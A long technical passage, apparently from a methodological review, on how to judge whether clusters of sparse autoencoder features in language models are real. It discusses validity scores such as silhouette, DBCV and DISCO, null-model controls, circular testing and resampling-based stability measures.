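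Software often wrongly treats noise as one cluster by default, because it reads the noise label as another cluster number. Noise features are mostly unrelated, so they are about as far from each other as from the clusters, and their silhouettes are near 0. If 90% of features are noise and the rest have a mean silhouette of 0.5, the overall score is only about 0.05. Entezari notes that a popular R package labels noise as 0, while the DISCO software uses −1. If the user does not convert the labels, DISCO counts all the noise as one extra cluster without a warning.

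DBCV weights each cluster by its share of all features, including noise, so the score is the clusters' average quality multiplied by coverage, the fraction of features that are in clusters. With 90% noise, as in the Gemma clusterings by Lim and colleagues, DBCV cannot exceed 0.10 even if every cluster is perfect. With 65% noise, as in their best GPT-2 layer, the limit is 0.35. Dividing DBCV by coverage gives the average quality of the clusters themselves. A DBCV of 0.09 would mean an average of 0.90 in the first case, which is excellent, and 0.26 in the second, which is mediocre.

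**Scoring each noise label.** Only DISCO does this. Beer and colleagues demonstrated the difference with four versions of a dataset that has four clear clusters:

| Version | Good labels? | DBCV | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters only | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Scattered extra points, labelled as noise | Yes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Extra points inside the clusters, labelled as noise | No | 0.50 | 0.23 |
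| Scattered extra points, assigned to clusters | No | −0.83 | 0.25 |

DBCV is 0.50 whether the noise labels are right or wrong, because only the number of noise labels affects the score, not which points have them. DISCO is high for both good labellings and low for both bad ones.

Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, defend multiplying a score by coverage and apply this correction to every score they test. They argue that it discourages clusterings that cover only the densest regions and leave out most of the data. The correction is reasonable if most points should belong to a cluster, but it is less suitable for features, since many of them may not belong to one.

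DISCO's approach can also fail on feature vectors, because it judges noise by comparison with the existing clusters. In the earlier example of a family of 50 features, HDBSCAN returned two sets of three near-duplicates and labelled the other 44 members as noise. If those 50 features were the whole dataset, the scores would be:

- Silhouette without the noise: 0.90
- DBCV: 0.11
- DISCO: at least 0.91

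The DISCO score is excellent because the 44 features are much farther apart than the near-duplicates, so labeling the 44 as noise looks correct. Only DBCV indicates that the clustering has discarded most of a family, and only because its score falls when coverage falls.

One loose cluster can have the opposite effect. Suppose the loosest cluster in a dictionary has a core distance of 0.7, and the noise features, which are nearly unrelated to everything, have core distances of 0.9. Each noise feature scores at most 0.22. If 90% of features are noise, DISCO could not exceed 0.30 even if every label were right. In high dimensions, the cosine distance between unrelated features is rarely much more than 1, so noise cannot be much sparser than a loose cluster.

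### DBCV depends on the order of the points

DBCV can give different scores for the same clustering when the rows of the data are in a different order. Many pairs of points have exactly the same mutual reachability distance, so a cluster can have several equally short spanning trees. Which tree the software builds can depend on the order of the points. DBCV ignores the tips of the tree, and these can differ from one tree to another.

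Beer and colleagues measured how much row order affects DBCV by shuffling benchmark datasets ten times. For the true labels of one dataset with 399 points, DBCV averaged 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a difference of 0.05 between two sets of HDBSCAN settings could come from row order alone. Averaging over several shuffles reduces this variation. DISCO avoids it because the longest step on the path between two points is the same in every minimum spanning tree.

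DBCV is also very sensitive to a few wrong labels. On a dataset of two interlocking half-moons, Beer and colleagues found that DBCV fell to −1, its lowest possible value, when only 2 of the 50 points in each cluster had the wrong label. A single mislabeled point can create a link across the gap between clusters.

DBCV scores also depend on the software used to compute them. DBCV's creators recommend squared Euclidean distance, but the hdbscan package uses ordinary Euclidean distance by default. For vectors of length one, squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. Doubling every distance doesn't change the score, so these two measures give the same result, but ordinary Euclidean distance gives a different one. The package also has two functions that quickly approximate DBCV. Giers and colleagues found that the two gave slightly different results, so they considered both and used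 them only to compare settings on the same dataset.

### Which score agrees best with known labels?

Silhouette agrees with known labels at least as well as DBCV when clusters are round, but density-based scores such as DBCV agree better when clusters have irregular shapes. Researchers test this by scoring many clusterings of data whose true groups are known, then checking whether the clusterings closest to those groups score highest.

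Simpson and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 26 scores, eight clustering algorithms and 16,177 new synthetic datasets. The datasets have 2 to 50 clusters in 2 to 200 dimensions, and some include 10% noise. For each dataset and algorithm, they varied the number of clusters and recorded how often the clustering with the best score was also the closest to the true labels. They also measured the rank correlation between each score and closeness to the true labels, which is 1 if both put the clusterings in the same order.

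| Score | Chose the best clustering | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 57.2% | 0.69 |
| DBCV | 54.5% | 0.62 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 47.6% | 0.32 |

Silhouette ranked first of the 26 on both measures. The result is more credible because Campello helped to create both HDBSCAN and DBCV, so he had no obvious reason to favour silhouette. But silhouette works best on round clusters, and every cluster in the benchmark was roughly round. DBCV did almost as well, even though round clusters don't give it the same advantage.

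Davies–Bouldin did poorly mainly when comparing clusterings that had too many clusters. This weakness is serious for SAE features because a researcher may need to know whether HDBSCAN has split a family. Davies–Bouldin also did poorly in a smaller test that used a single clustering algorithm. Hassan, Tayfor and colleagues (2024), in *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices*, found that silhouette identified the right number of clusters in 8 of 14 trials and Davies–Bouldin in 5.

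Even the best score in the large benchmark failed to identify the best clustering about 43% of the time. On an older set of 972 simpler datasets, with compact and well-separated clusters, silhouette and DBCV were both right in 79.6% of cases. The scores' accuracy therefore depends heavily on how clear the clusters are, and feature vectors probably resemble the harder datasets more. A sensible approach is to compute silhouette and one density score, and to look closely at any clusterings that the two rank differently.

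The benchmark has another limit, which matters more for features than the shape of the clusters does. Every dataset contained real clusters, and Simpson and colleagues removed the cases in which no candidate clustering came reasonably close to the truth (about 11.5%), since no score can usefully rank a set of bad answers. The results therefore show only how well a score identifies a good clustering when the candidates include at least one, and a researcher with a new SAE does not know whether they do.

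Simpson and colleagues did not test DISCO, so most of the evidence for it comes from its creators. Beer and colleagues made about ten clusterings of each of 19 datasets, including some with random labels, and correlated each score with agreement with the true labels. DISCO did well on most of the synthetic datasets, which have density-based clusters. The results on five real datasets were less favourable:

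| Dataset | DISCO | Silhouette | DBCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL20 (images of 20 objects) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Optdigits (handwritten digits) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Pendigits (handwritten digits) | 0.44 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| HTRU2 (two classes of very different size) | 0.37 | 0.64 | −0.35 |
| CMU faces (face images) | 0.11 | 0.66 | Too few results |

Silhouette tracked the true labels better than DISCO on four of the five datasets, probably because these categories do not form dense regions with gaps between them. Even the true labels of Pendigits get a DISCO score of only 0.11. That low score may accurately reflect that the digits are not density-based clusters, but it makes DISCO a poor guide to the categories people care about. The same could be true of features, because a family of features with a common meaning need not have empty space around it.

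With only about ten clusterings per dataset, these correlations are rough. They still give no reason to treat DISCO as a replacement for silhouette.

### Scoring the map or the feature vectors

A score on UMAP coordinates measures how well separated the clusters are on the map, which can be very different from how well separated the feature vectors are. The ten-feature example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every cosine distance D becomes 0.9 + 0.1D. Groups A, B and C still have the same order of neighbours, but everything is now almost equally far apart:

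| Distance | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Within A | 0.20 | 0.920 |
| Within B | 0.30 | 0.930 |
| Within C | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| Between A and B | 0.50 | 0.950 |
| Between C and the rest | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| Silhouette of A, B and C | 0.59 | 0.04 |

This change does not affect UMAP's weights, so any score computed on the map stays the same with the same seed. But the silhouette of the feature vectors falls from 0.59 to 0.04, and features in A now have a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with each other.

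Display settings can also change a map score. For example, setting min_dist to 0 packs the points more tightly, which usually raises the silhouette score even though the features are the same.

The alternative is to score the clusters on the original vectors, but many scores lose their meaning in high dimensions, as Wang and Ye (2024) explain in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*. If the points come from a single distribution whose distances become more alike as dimensions are added, the ratio of b(i) to a(i) approaches 1, and silhouette approaches 0 for any clustering. They conclude that scores on raw high-dimensional data are unreliable.

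Their argument is more persuasive for images, where distances between raw pixels barely reflect what a picture shows, than for feature vectors. The claim about feature vectors is that some point in similar directions, which the original distances measure directly. Features with cosines of 0.7 remain much closer to each other than to unrelated features, however many dimensions there are. If silhouette is near 0 on the original vectors, the members of each cluster are probably hardly closer to each other than to other features.

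### Why scores from different spaces are not comparable

Wang and Ye also studied the common practice of scoring each clustering in the space that produced it and choosing the one with the higher score. They prove that this can select the worse clustering even if the score ranks clusterings perfectly within each space. This can happen when the difference between two spaces affects the score more than the difference between two clusterings does, and more data does not prevent it.

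Suppose a researcher makes one UMAP map with 15 neighbours and another with 50, clusters each, and gets silhouettes of 0.55 and 0.70. The second score may be higher only because UMAP placed the groups farther apart in that map. A fair comparison would score both clusterings on the same original vectors, with the same distance, the same set of features and the same rule for handling noise.

Wang and Ye's solution is to score every clustering in every available space, find the spaces that rank the clusterings in similar orders, and combine the scores from those spaces. Researchers could similarly check whether two clusterings of features rank in the same order when scored on decoder vectors and on activation patterns. Agreement between several UMAP maps would be less convincing, because all the maps can share the same distortion.

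Comparing models is even harder. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B have activation spaces of different sizes and SAEs of different sizes, so they share no set of vectors on which to score both. A silhouette of 0.3 in one and 0.2 in the other does not show that the first model has clearer families. Each score would first have to be compared with what chance produces in its own space.

Even within one space, the silhouette depends on the choice of distance. For three clusters, the ten-feature example has a silhouette of 0.59 with cosine distance and 0.37 with Euclidean distance on the same unit-length vectors. Under a general rule that a silhouette above 0.5 is good, the same clusters would pass with cosine distance and fail with Euclidean distance. Entezari adds that such rules do not carry over to DISCO, because its values tend to be lower, and recommends using DISCO to compare clusterings of the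 same data.

### Tuning on a score and then citing it

Many researchers use an internal score to choose HDBSCAN's settings. This is legitimate, but the best score is then poor evidence that the clusters are real.

If a researcher tries many settings and reports the best score, that score will be higher than a typical one even if the differences between settings are random. Suppose 200 settings produce scores that vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would typically be about 0.24. Neighbouring settings often produce similar clusters, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the reader cannot tell by how much. Giers and colleagues used approximate DBCV scores to select among 200 combinations of settings.

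The other reason is that HDBSCAN finds dense groups with sparser space around them, DBCV gives such groups high scores, and both measure distance in the same way. A good DBCV score shows that HDBSCAN found such groups, but it is little independent evidence that the groups are families.

The circularity grows if the score is also used to choose the data. In *Alternate states and intermingledness in complex high-dimensional systems*, Datseris, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) look for distinct states in climate simulations. They use mean silhouette to set the radius of a DBSCAN variant, and again to choose which measurements to cluster. For the second step, they multiply silhouette by a term that rises with the number of groups and falls with the number of measurements and unclustered points. A procedure that searches for the measurements with the best separation will tend to find some separation.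 Datseris and colleagues handle this well by testing the method on three datasets that experts had already analysed, so they don't rely on silhouette alone.

A researcher clustering features could choose the settings on one layer of a model and report the scores that the same settings give on other layers. The researcher could also tune the settings on decoder vectors and then judge the clusters with evidence not used in the tuning, such as activations on new text.

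It is also better to report the scores for all the settings than only the best one. Entezari gives an example with two half-moons and some scattered noise. With HDBSCAN's neighbour setting at 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50, DISCO was −0.21, 0.45, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.37. The score barely changes between 5 and 20, so the exact choice hardly matters in that range. A single high score between two low ones would be suspicious.

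### What to report with a score

A reader needs several facts to interpret an internal score:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The score and the software | Versions of DBCV differ, and DISCO has a neighbour setting |
| The space | Original vectors and UMAP coordinates can give opposite impressions |
| The distance | Cosine and Euclidean distance give different values for the same clusters |
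| The noise rule | Dropping, penalising and scoring noise can change the ranking |
| Coverage | A high score may describe only a small part of the dictionary |
| How the settings were chosen | A score used for tuning is not independent evidence |
| Values for each cluster | An average can hide bad clusters |

The last item matters most when clusters differ in size. Suppose an HDBSCAN run finds one cluster of 500 features with a mean silhouette of 0.05 and 50 clusters of 5 features with a mean of 0.60. The average silhouette is 0.23 over features and 0.59 over clusters. The formula that Wang and Ye use averages over clusters. A reader couldn't tell from either average that the run found 50 tight groups and one large group with almost no separation. A list or histogram of the cluster scores would show this, as well as which clusters to examine first.

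## Would feature vectors without separate families also form clusters?

Feature vectors without separate families could easily form clusters. K-means always returns clusters, and HDBSCAN can pick up groups of features that are close together by chance. A cluster is therefore evidence of a family only if the same analysis would rarely produce one like it from vectors without families. Researchers can check this with a null model, which is control data that lacks the claimed structure but otherwise resembles the real data.

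### Running the analysis on control data

The researcher makes a control set with as many vectors as the SAE has features and runs the whole analysis on it, including any UMAP step, the search for good settings and the rule for handling noise points. Leaving out the search would give the real features an unfair advantage, because the best of many settings tends to score well by chance.

After m control runs, the p-value is

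p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

where b is the number of control runs that did at least as well as the real data. If none of 99 control runs did as well, p is 0.01. Many researchers use b/m instead, which Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show to be wrong. With 20 control runs and a cutoff of 0.05, b/m would give a false positive 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The number of clusters can be misleading, because random vectors sometimes break up into many tiny clusters. Suppose the real features form 800 clusters with 30% coverage and the control vectors form 1,000 clusters with 12% coverage. The real features are better clustered, even though they form fewer clusters. Researchers should report the cluster count, coverage and an internal score for both the real features and the control, and decide in advance which measure the p-value will use.

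Testing clusters one at a time takes far more control runs. Phipson and Smyth describe testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. With b/m, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. The correct formula avoids the zeros, but dividing a 0.05 cutoff among 2,600 clusters would require about 52,000 control runs. Fewer runs are enough if only the best cluster from each is recorded and b is the number of runs whose best cluster matches or beats the real one.

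### Random directions are too easy to beat

The simplest null model is a set of directions drawn uniformly at random. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two such directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. In a set of 24,576, a direction and its nearest neighbor typically have a cosine of only about 0.15, and the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.21.

Any two features with a cosine of 0.7 are therefore far more similar than this null model predicts, so a dictionary with a few near-duplicates would pass the test. Passing only rules out completely random feature directions, which hardly anyone expects.

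Feature vectors can also have higher cosines than random directions without forming any groups. If they all lean slightly the same way, so that their average has a length of 0.3, the mean cosine between them is 0.09. Cosines also vary more if the vectors differ a lot along a few directions and little along the rest.

### Harder null models

A better null model reproduces both properties. The researcher computes the mean and covariance of the real feature vectors, draws the same number of vectors from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and scales them to length one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar recipe to give SAEs random starting directions, but took the covariance from the model's activations. If the real features form more or tighter clusters than these control vectors, the overall shape of the cloud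 cannot explain the difference. The method is less suitable for testing a few very large clusters, because they affect the covariance and so partly carry over to the control.

SAE training might also create clusters by itself. Researchers could test this by training an SAE on artificial activations built from features with no families. Korznikov and colleagues made suitable data, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They did not cluster the features that the SAEs learned, but their results show that we can't assume the learned features would be as unclustered as the true ones. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. One design found only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8.

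To test whether clusters reflect what a language model has learned, researchers can train an SAE on a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such SAEs on random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest model, automatic explanations were about as accurate for the random versions' features as for the trained model's. However, the random versions' features tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, even in later layers, where the trained model's features became less tied to single tokens.

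Heap and colleagues did not cluster the features, but two of their random models would be suitable controls for clusters such as the compass directions that Lim and colleagues found in GPT-2. One model keeps the trained token embeddings and randomises everything between them and the output, so a cluster that still forms probably comes from similar embeddings. The other also randomises the embeddings, which removes that similarity.

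*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only slight similarity between SAE features from trained and randomised models, even in the same layer. Features from SAEs trained separately on the trained model were more alike. This hints that random models would give different clusters, but the study compared the overall arrangement of features, and two different arrangements could be equally clustered.

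| Null model | What it keeps | What a better result on real features would show |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random directions | Number of features and dimensions | The features do not point in random directions |
| Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance | The broad shape of the cloud as well | There are dense groups that the broad shape does not explain |
| SAE trained on artificial activations without families | The SAE's training method | SAE training alone does not explain the clusters |
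| SAE trained on a model with random weights | The text, the model's architecture and the SAE's training method | The clusters depend on what the model learned |

The last null model takes the most computing time because every run needs a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE. At that rate, the 19 or more control runs needed for a p-value of 0.05 would take at least nine and a half days. One or two runs are still useful, but they are too few to give a small p-value.

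These controls are needed even when the features have good labels. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, or with the decoder kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

### Tests on the features of Gemma

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compared the SAE features of Gemma-2-2B with several null models, including an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud with the same spread in every direction. In such a cloud, every principal component has the same variance, apart from sampling error. In layer 12, the variance of the features' k-th component instead fell roughly as k^−0.47. The exponent was −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24, so the features are spread most unevenly in the middle of the model. The decline was much steeper for SAE features than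 for the model's activations.

This rules out an isotropic Gaussian, but a single stretched cloud with no clusters would give the same result. If the layer 12 pattern held across all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, it would raise the standard deviation of the cosines between random vectors only from 0.021 to about 0.029.

Li and colleagues then looked for clustering with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a given covariance, a Gaussian has the highest possible entropy. They defined the clustering entropy of a layer as

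clustering entropy = H_Gauss − H

where H_Gauss is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance, and H is an estimate for the features based on distances between near neighbours. A higher value should therefore mean more structure. But Li and colleagues report that clustering entropy is lower in the middle layers and also that the features there are especially clustered. Under their own definition, these statements contradict each other, unless the plotted quantity is really H. The paper therefore does not settle which layers are the most clustered.

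The formula printed for H also leaves out a standard term for the volume of a ball, which is about −91 in the 100 dimensions they used. The omission does not change the comparison between layers, but it makes the measured difference from a Gaussian unreliable. Estimating the entropy of simulated Gaussian vectors with the same code would be safer, because any error would affect both estimates equally. Even a correct result would not by itself show that the features form clusters, because features along a curve also have lower entropy than a Gaussian.

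The strongest result concerns features that fire together. Li and colleagues counted how often each pair of about 16,000 layer 12 features fired in the same block of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. Without using the decoder vectors, they then applied spectral clustering to divide the features into groups they call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

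They tested in two ways whether the lobes match the directions of the features:

- They clustered the decoder vectors separately and measured the agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels.
- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector and tested it on the 20% of features it had not seen. It beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

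These figures leave no real doubt that features that fire together tend to point in similar directions. They don't measure how strong the tendency is, because with 16,000 features even a weak link is many standard deviations from chance. For two lobes of equal size, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06. Two groupings would get that score if they agreed on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

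The tests also don't show that the lobes are separate, because spectral clustering returns as many lobes as the researcher asks for. If the features varied continuously from pure code through technical documentation to ordinary prose, splitting them in the middle would still produce two lobes that pass both tests.

### Clusters cut from a continuum

Smooth ranges like this are a realistic alternative to separate families. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents temperatures, ages, colours and other gradual concepts along curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. An SAE has only straight directions with which to represent a curved shape, and they describe three ways it can do so:

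- **Capture:** a few features fire together everywhere on the manifold and act as its coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own small stretch, and features for different stretches rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** many features cover stretches that partly overlap.

They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and mostly found dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, gives an example from the temperature manifold, where one feature fires for cold weather at one end and another fires for extreme heat at the other. If a clustering algorithm split such a manifold in the middle, a researcher could report a cold-weather family and a hot-weather family. The two families would be easy to label and would fire on different texts, but the border between them would be arbitrary.

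Some manifolds can be divided in more than one natural way. On the manifold of calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that fire on years with a particular last digit and others that carry information about the decade. The first kind groups 1984 with 1974 and 1994, and the second groups it with 1983 and 1985.

Decoder vectors may also fail to bring the features of one manifold together. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each from the manifolds for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity did not separate the three sets, but two measures based on firing patterns did. One was how often a feature fires when another does. The other came from an Ising model, a tool from physics that assigns probabilities to patterns of on and off:

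p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ reflects how often it fires. Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between features i and j after the model accounts for all the others. Strongly negative links are informative too, because the features of a shattered manifold exclude one another. The test shows that cosine similarity can miss a manifold, but not that it usually does. It used only nine features, and Engels and colleagues found weekdays by cosine similarity.

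HDBSCAN is less likely than k-means to cut up a continuum, because it splits data at gaps. But gaps also arise by chance in a continuum. If 60 features are placed at random around a circle, the widest gap between neighbours is on average 4.7 times the mean gap.

False clusters can look convincing, as research on brain recordings shows. Researchers often use k-means to sort electroencephalography (EEG) signals into a handful of "microstates". In *Clustering without clusters*, von Wegner and Hermann (2026) applied the same method to four simulated systems, each of which moves through a single connected set of states. A standard criterion, the median of the cluster counts from seven measures, gave about four to eight clusters for every system. The version they used cannot give fewer than four, so part of this result was guaranteed. The cluster centres also fell in nearly the same places across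 50 simulations, which many in the field would take as a sign of real clusters.

HDBSCAN found one cluster in each simulated system and one in the real EEG data. However, von Wegner and Hermann had set cluster_selection_epsilon to 0.35 times the median distance between points, to stop HDBSCAN from breaking thin curves into tiny clusters. This setting favours a single cluster, although HDBSCAN did find the right number in artificial data with four to eight separate groups. For feature vectors, where the median cosine distance is about 1, the same rule would give a threshold of about 0.35. Lim and colleagues used 0.3, so their clusters already had some protection against such splitting. Anyone who repeats the test on features should turn on allow_single_cluster.

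Von Wegner and Hermann also linked points at increasing distances and counted the connected pieces. The count stays level over a range of distances if the groups are well separated, but falls smoothly if the points form a continuum. It fell smoothly for the EEG data and all four simulations. This check would work better on a small neighbourhood of features than on a whole dictionary, where thousands of isolated features could hide the range in which the count stays level.

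A continuum can also serve as a null model. To test the border between two neighbouring clusters, a researcher could fit a smooth curve or surface through both, scatter the same number of points over it at random, and count how often the same analysis splits these points in two. If it often splits them, the border is probably not real.

### Does visible structure go beyond superposition?

UMAP maps of features often contain rich structure, and some researchers think this reveals a gap in the theory of superposition. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 Apollo Research essay by J. Mendel, describes a hypothetical person who has a perfect list of a model's features and knows when each one fires. If superposition fully explained how features are arranged, their exact directions would not matter as long as they were nearly at right angles, and a UMAP map of them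 would look random, but the days of the week, for example, lie in order on a circle. Mendel concludes that the placement of features carries information that models probably use and that researchers do not yet have the concepts to describe.

Maps are weaker evidence than they seem because UMAP can turn tiny differences in distance into visible groups. A map of feature vectors should therefore be compared with a map of random vectors that have the same mean and covariance, made with the same settings. Mendel also allows that a more sophisticated version of superposition could include correlations between features, which may explain much of the structure.

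*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tested whether correlations can produce clusters. It trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage, using far fewer than 10,000 dimensions. Words that often appear together ended up with similar directions, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. With 200 dimensions, the words formed distinct clusters by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but became distinct again when training also penalised large weights. Correlated data and a limited number of dimensions are therefore enough to produce clusters by topic.

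Another of its experiments supports Mendel. A network learned to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities, yet the network arranged the cities as a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. The map exists because the network computes with it, not because of correlations in the data.

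Clusters on a map are therefore poor evidence for Mendel's conclusion, much weaker than ordered shapes that a model has been shown to use. Researchers could test whether correlations between features explain the clusters in a language model. They would record which SAE features fire together and train the same kind of small autoencoder on that record, with as many dimensions as the model's activations. If the autoencoder reproduced a cluster, correlations would be enough to explain it. A cluster that it failed to reproduce would be more likely to reflect something that superposition leaves out.

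### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Researchers cannot confirm clusters by showing that they differ significantly if the test uses the same data as the clustering. Suppose 100 values come from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher splits them at the median. The averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6, and an ordinary t-test will give a t of about 13 and a p-value far below one in a billion. The test is valid only if the researcher chose the groups without looking at the values, but here the values determined the groups.

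Testing whether cosines are higher within clusters than between them makes the same mistake, because the algorithm already grouped the features by closeness. Splitting the features into two halves does not help. If the researcher finds the cutoff on one half of the values and applies it to the other half, the averages still differ by about 1.6, because each value determines its own group.

Li and colleagues' search for analogies has a related weakness. They looked for sets of four features that form a parallelogram, as in the classic example of man, woman, king and queen, but found mostly noise. They then applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, to the model's activations for words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. The parallelograms became much clearer. Li and colleagues argue that the method removed distractions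 such as word length, which is plausible, but some improvement was inevitable because the method chose its directions using the labels of the relations it was meant to reveal. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, it can separate even randomly labelled groups. Testing it on word pairs left out of the analysis would show how much of the improvement reflects structure in the activations rather than fitting to the labels.

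Their lobe classifier avoids this mistake. They identified the lobes from firing patterns, used the classifier to predict each feature's lobe from its decoder vector, and scored it on features it had not seen.

A researcher who has only the decoder vectors can run the same test on clusters from control data and use the (b + 1)/(m + 1) formula, because the control clusters went through the same selection. The alternative is to use evidence that was not used in the clustering. Even then, a significant result shows only that the clusters differ. Features from the two ends of a continuum would differ too, so a claim of separate families also needs evidence of a gap between them.

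## Do the same clusters come back when the analysis is repeated?

Some clusters come back when a researcher repeats the analysis, while others depend on a particular random seed, a few particular features or one trained SAE. Stability is the extent to which the same clusters return when the seed, features or SAE change. HDBSCAN's persistence score cannot measure stability because it comes from a single run.

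### What to change between runs

A researcher can change four things. The table lists them from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What changes | What the test can expose |
|---|---|
| The UMAP seed | Clusters that one random layout happened to produce |
| The sample of features | Clusters that depend on a few particular features |
| The settings | Clusters that appear only under one exact choice |
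| The SAE | Clusters that depend on one training run |

Changing the UMAP seed is a weak test because every run uses the same features, distances and settings, so the runs can share distortions. Cohen and colleagues repeated their semiconductor analysis with the same settings, and the normalised mutual information between runs was above 0.90, where 1 means identical clusterings. Yet the clusters missed both known types of fault. If HDBSCAN runs on the original vectors, there is no UMAP seed to change, and rerunning it on the same input doesn't test whether the clusters are stable.

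Leaving out a random part of the dictionary shows whether a cluster depends on a few features, such as one that links two otherwise separate groups. Small changes to the settings, such as raising n_neighbors from 30 to 40 or min_samples from 3 to 4, affect how the algorithms treat every feature. But a large change in min_cluster_size changes the level of detail, so it should produce different clusters.

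Of the four tests, only training a new SAE produces new features, so a cluster caused by an accident in one SAE's training could pass the other three every time.

### How to measure agreement

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 12 in one run may be cluster 305 in the next. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this problem by looking at pairs of features. Let P₁ be the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first run, P₂ the number in the second, I the number in both, and T the number of all possible pairs. Then

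E = P₁P₂ / T

ARI = (I − E) / ((P₁ + P₂)/2 − E)

E is the value of I expected by chance, so unrelated clusterings score about 0. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) makes the same kind of correction to mutual information:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / ((H₁ + H₂)/2 − E[MI])

MI is the mutual information between the two clusterings, E[MI] is its expected value by chance, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two clusterings. In *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020), Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues compared 16 measures of agreement and got the best results with ARI.

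Both indices describe a whole clustering. To follow one cluster C, a researcher can find the cluster D in the new run that has the highest Jaccard overlap with it:

J(C, D) = features in both C and D / features in C or D or both

If a family of 8 features keeps 6 and gains 2, the two versions have 6 features in common and 10 in total. Their overlap is therefore 0.6, even though the family kept three quarters of its members.

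The ten-feature example shows why both kinds of measure are useful. If one run finds A, B and C and the next merges A and B, the ARI is 0.59 and the AMI is 0.72. The Jaccard overlaps show which clusters changed, because C has an overlap of 1 while A and B each have 0.5. Hennig (2007), in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability*, emphasises that the same clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters, which a single overall figure would hide.

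### Noise can make two runs look alike

Two runs can appear to agree because both label most features as noise. If two unrelated runs each label 90% of features as noise, both will label a given feature as noise 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and both will put it in a cluster 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They will therefore agree on whether a feature is noise 82% of the time by chance.

ARI corrects for chance, but it can still be misleadingly high if the software treats noise as one large cluster. For example, two runs on a dictionary of 10,000 features might label the same 9,000 as noise and each divide the other 1,000 into 200 clusters of five, but in unrelated ways. No cluster would come back, yet the ARI would be above 0.999, because almost all the pairs that share a label would be pairs of noise features.

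Researchers should therefore also compute the index on only the features that both runs put in clusters, and report it with each run's coverage. They should state how many features remain, because if two unrelated runs each cluster 10% of the dictionary, only about 1% of it would be clustered in both.

The restricted index ignores features that move between a cluster and the noise. If a cluster of 8 features loses 2 to the noise and gains none, the index still shows perfect agreement. The Jaccard overlap is 0.75 if the researcher counts the lost features.

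### A resampling procedure

Hennig's method measures how often each cluster returns when the data change slightly. It can be adapted to features as follows:

1. Cluster the whole dictionary and keep the result as the reference.
2. Draw a random subset of the features and repeat the whole analysis on it, including any UMAP step.
3. Remove from each reference cluster the features that the subset lacks, then find the new cluster with the highest Jaccard overlap with the rest.
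4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times and average the overlaps for each reference cluster.
5. Do the same with control vectors that have no families.

Hennig wrote a function for this in the statistical language R. Its manual page, R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, suggests these readings of the average:

| Mean Jaccard overlap | Suggested reading |
|---|---|
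| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | Stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | A pattern may exist, but its exact members are doubtful |
| Below 0.6 | Not to be trusted |

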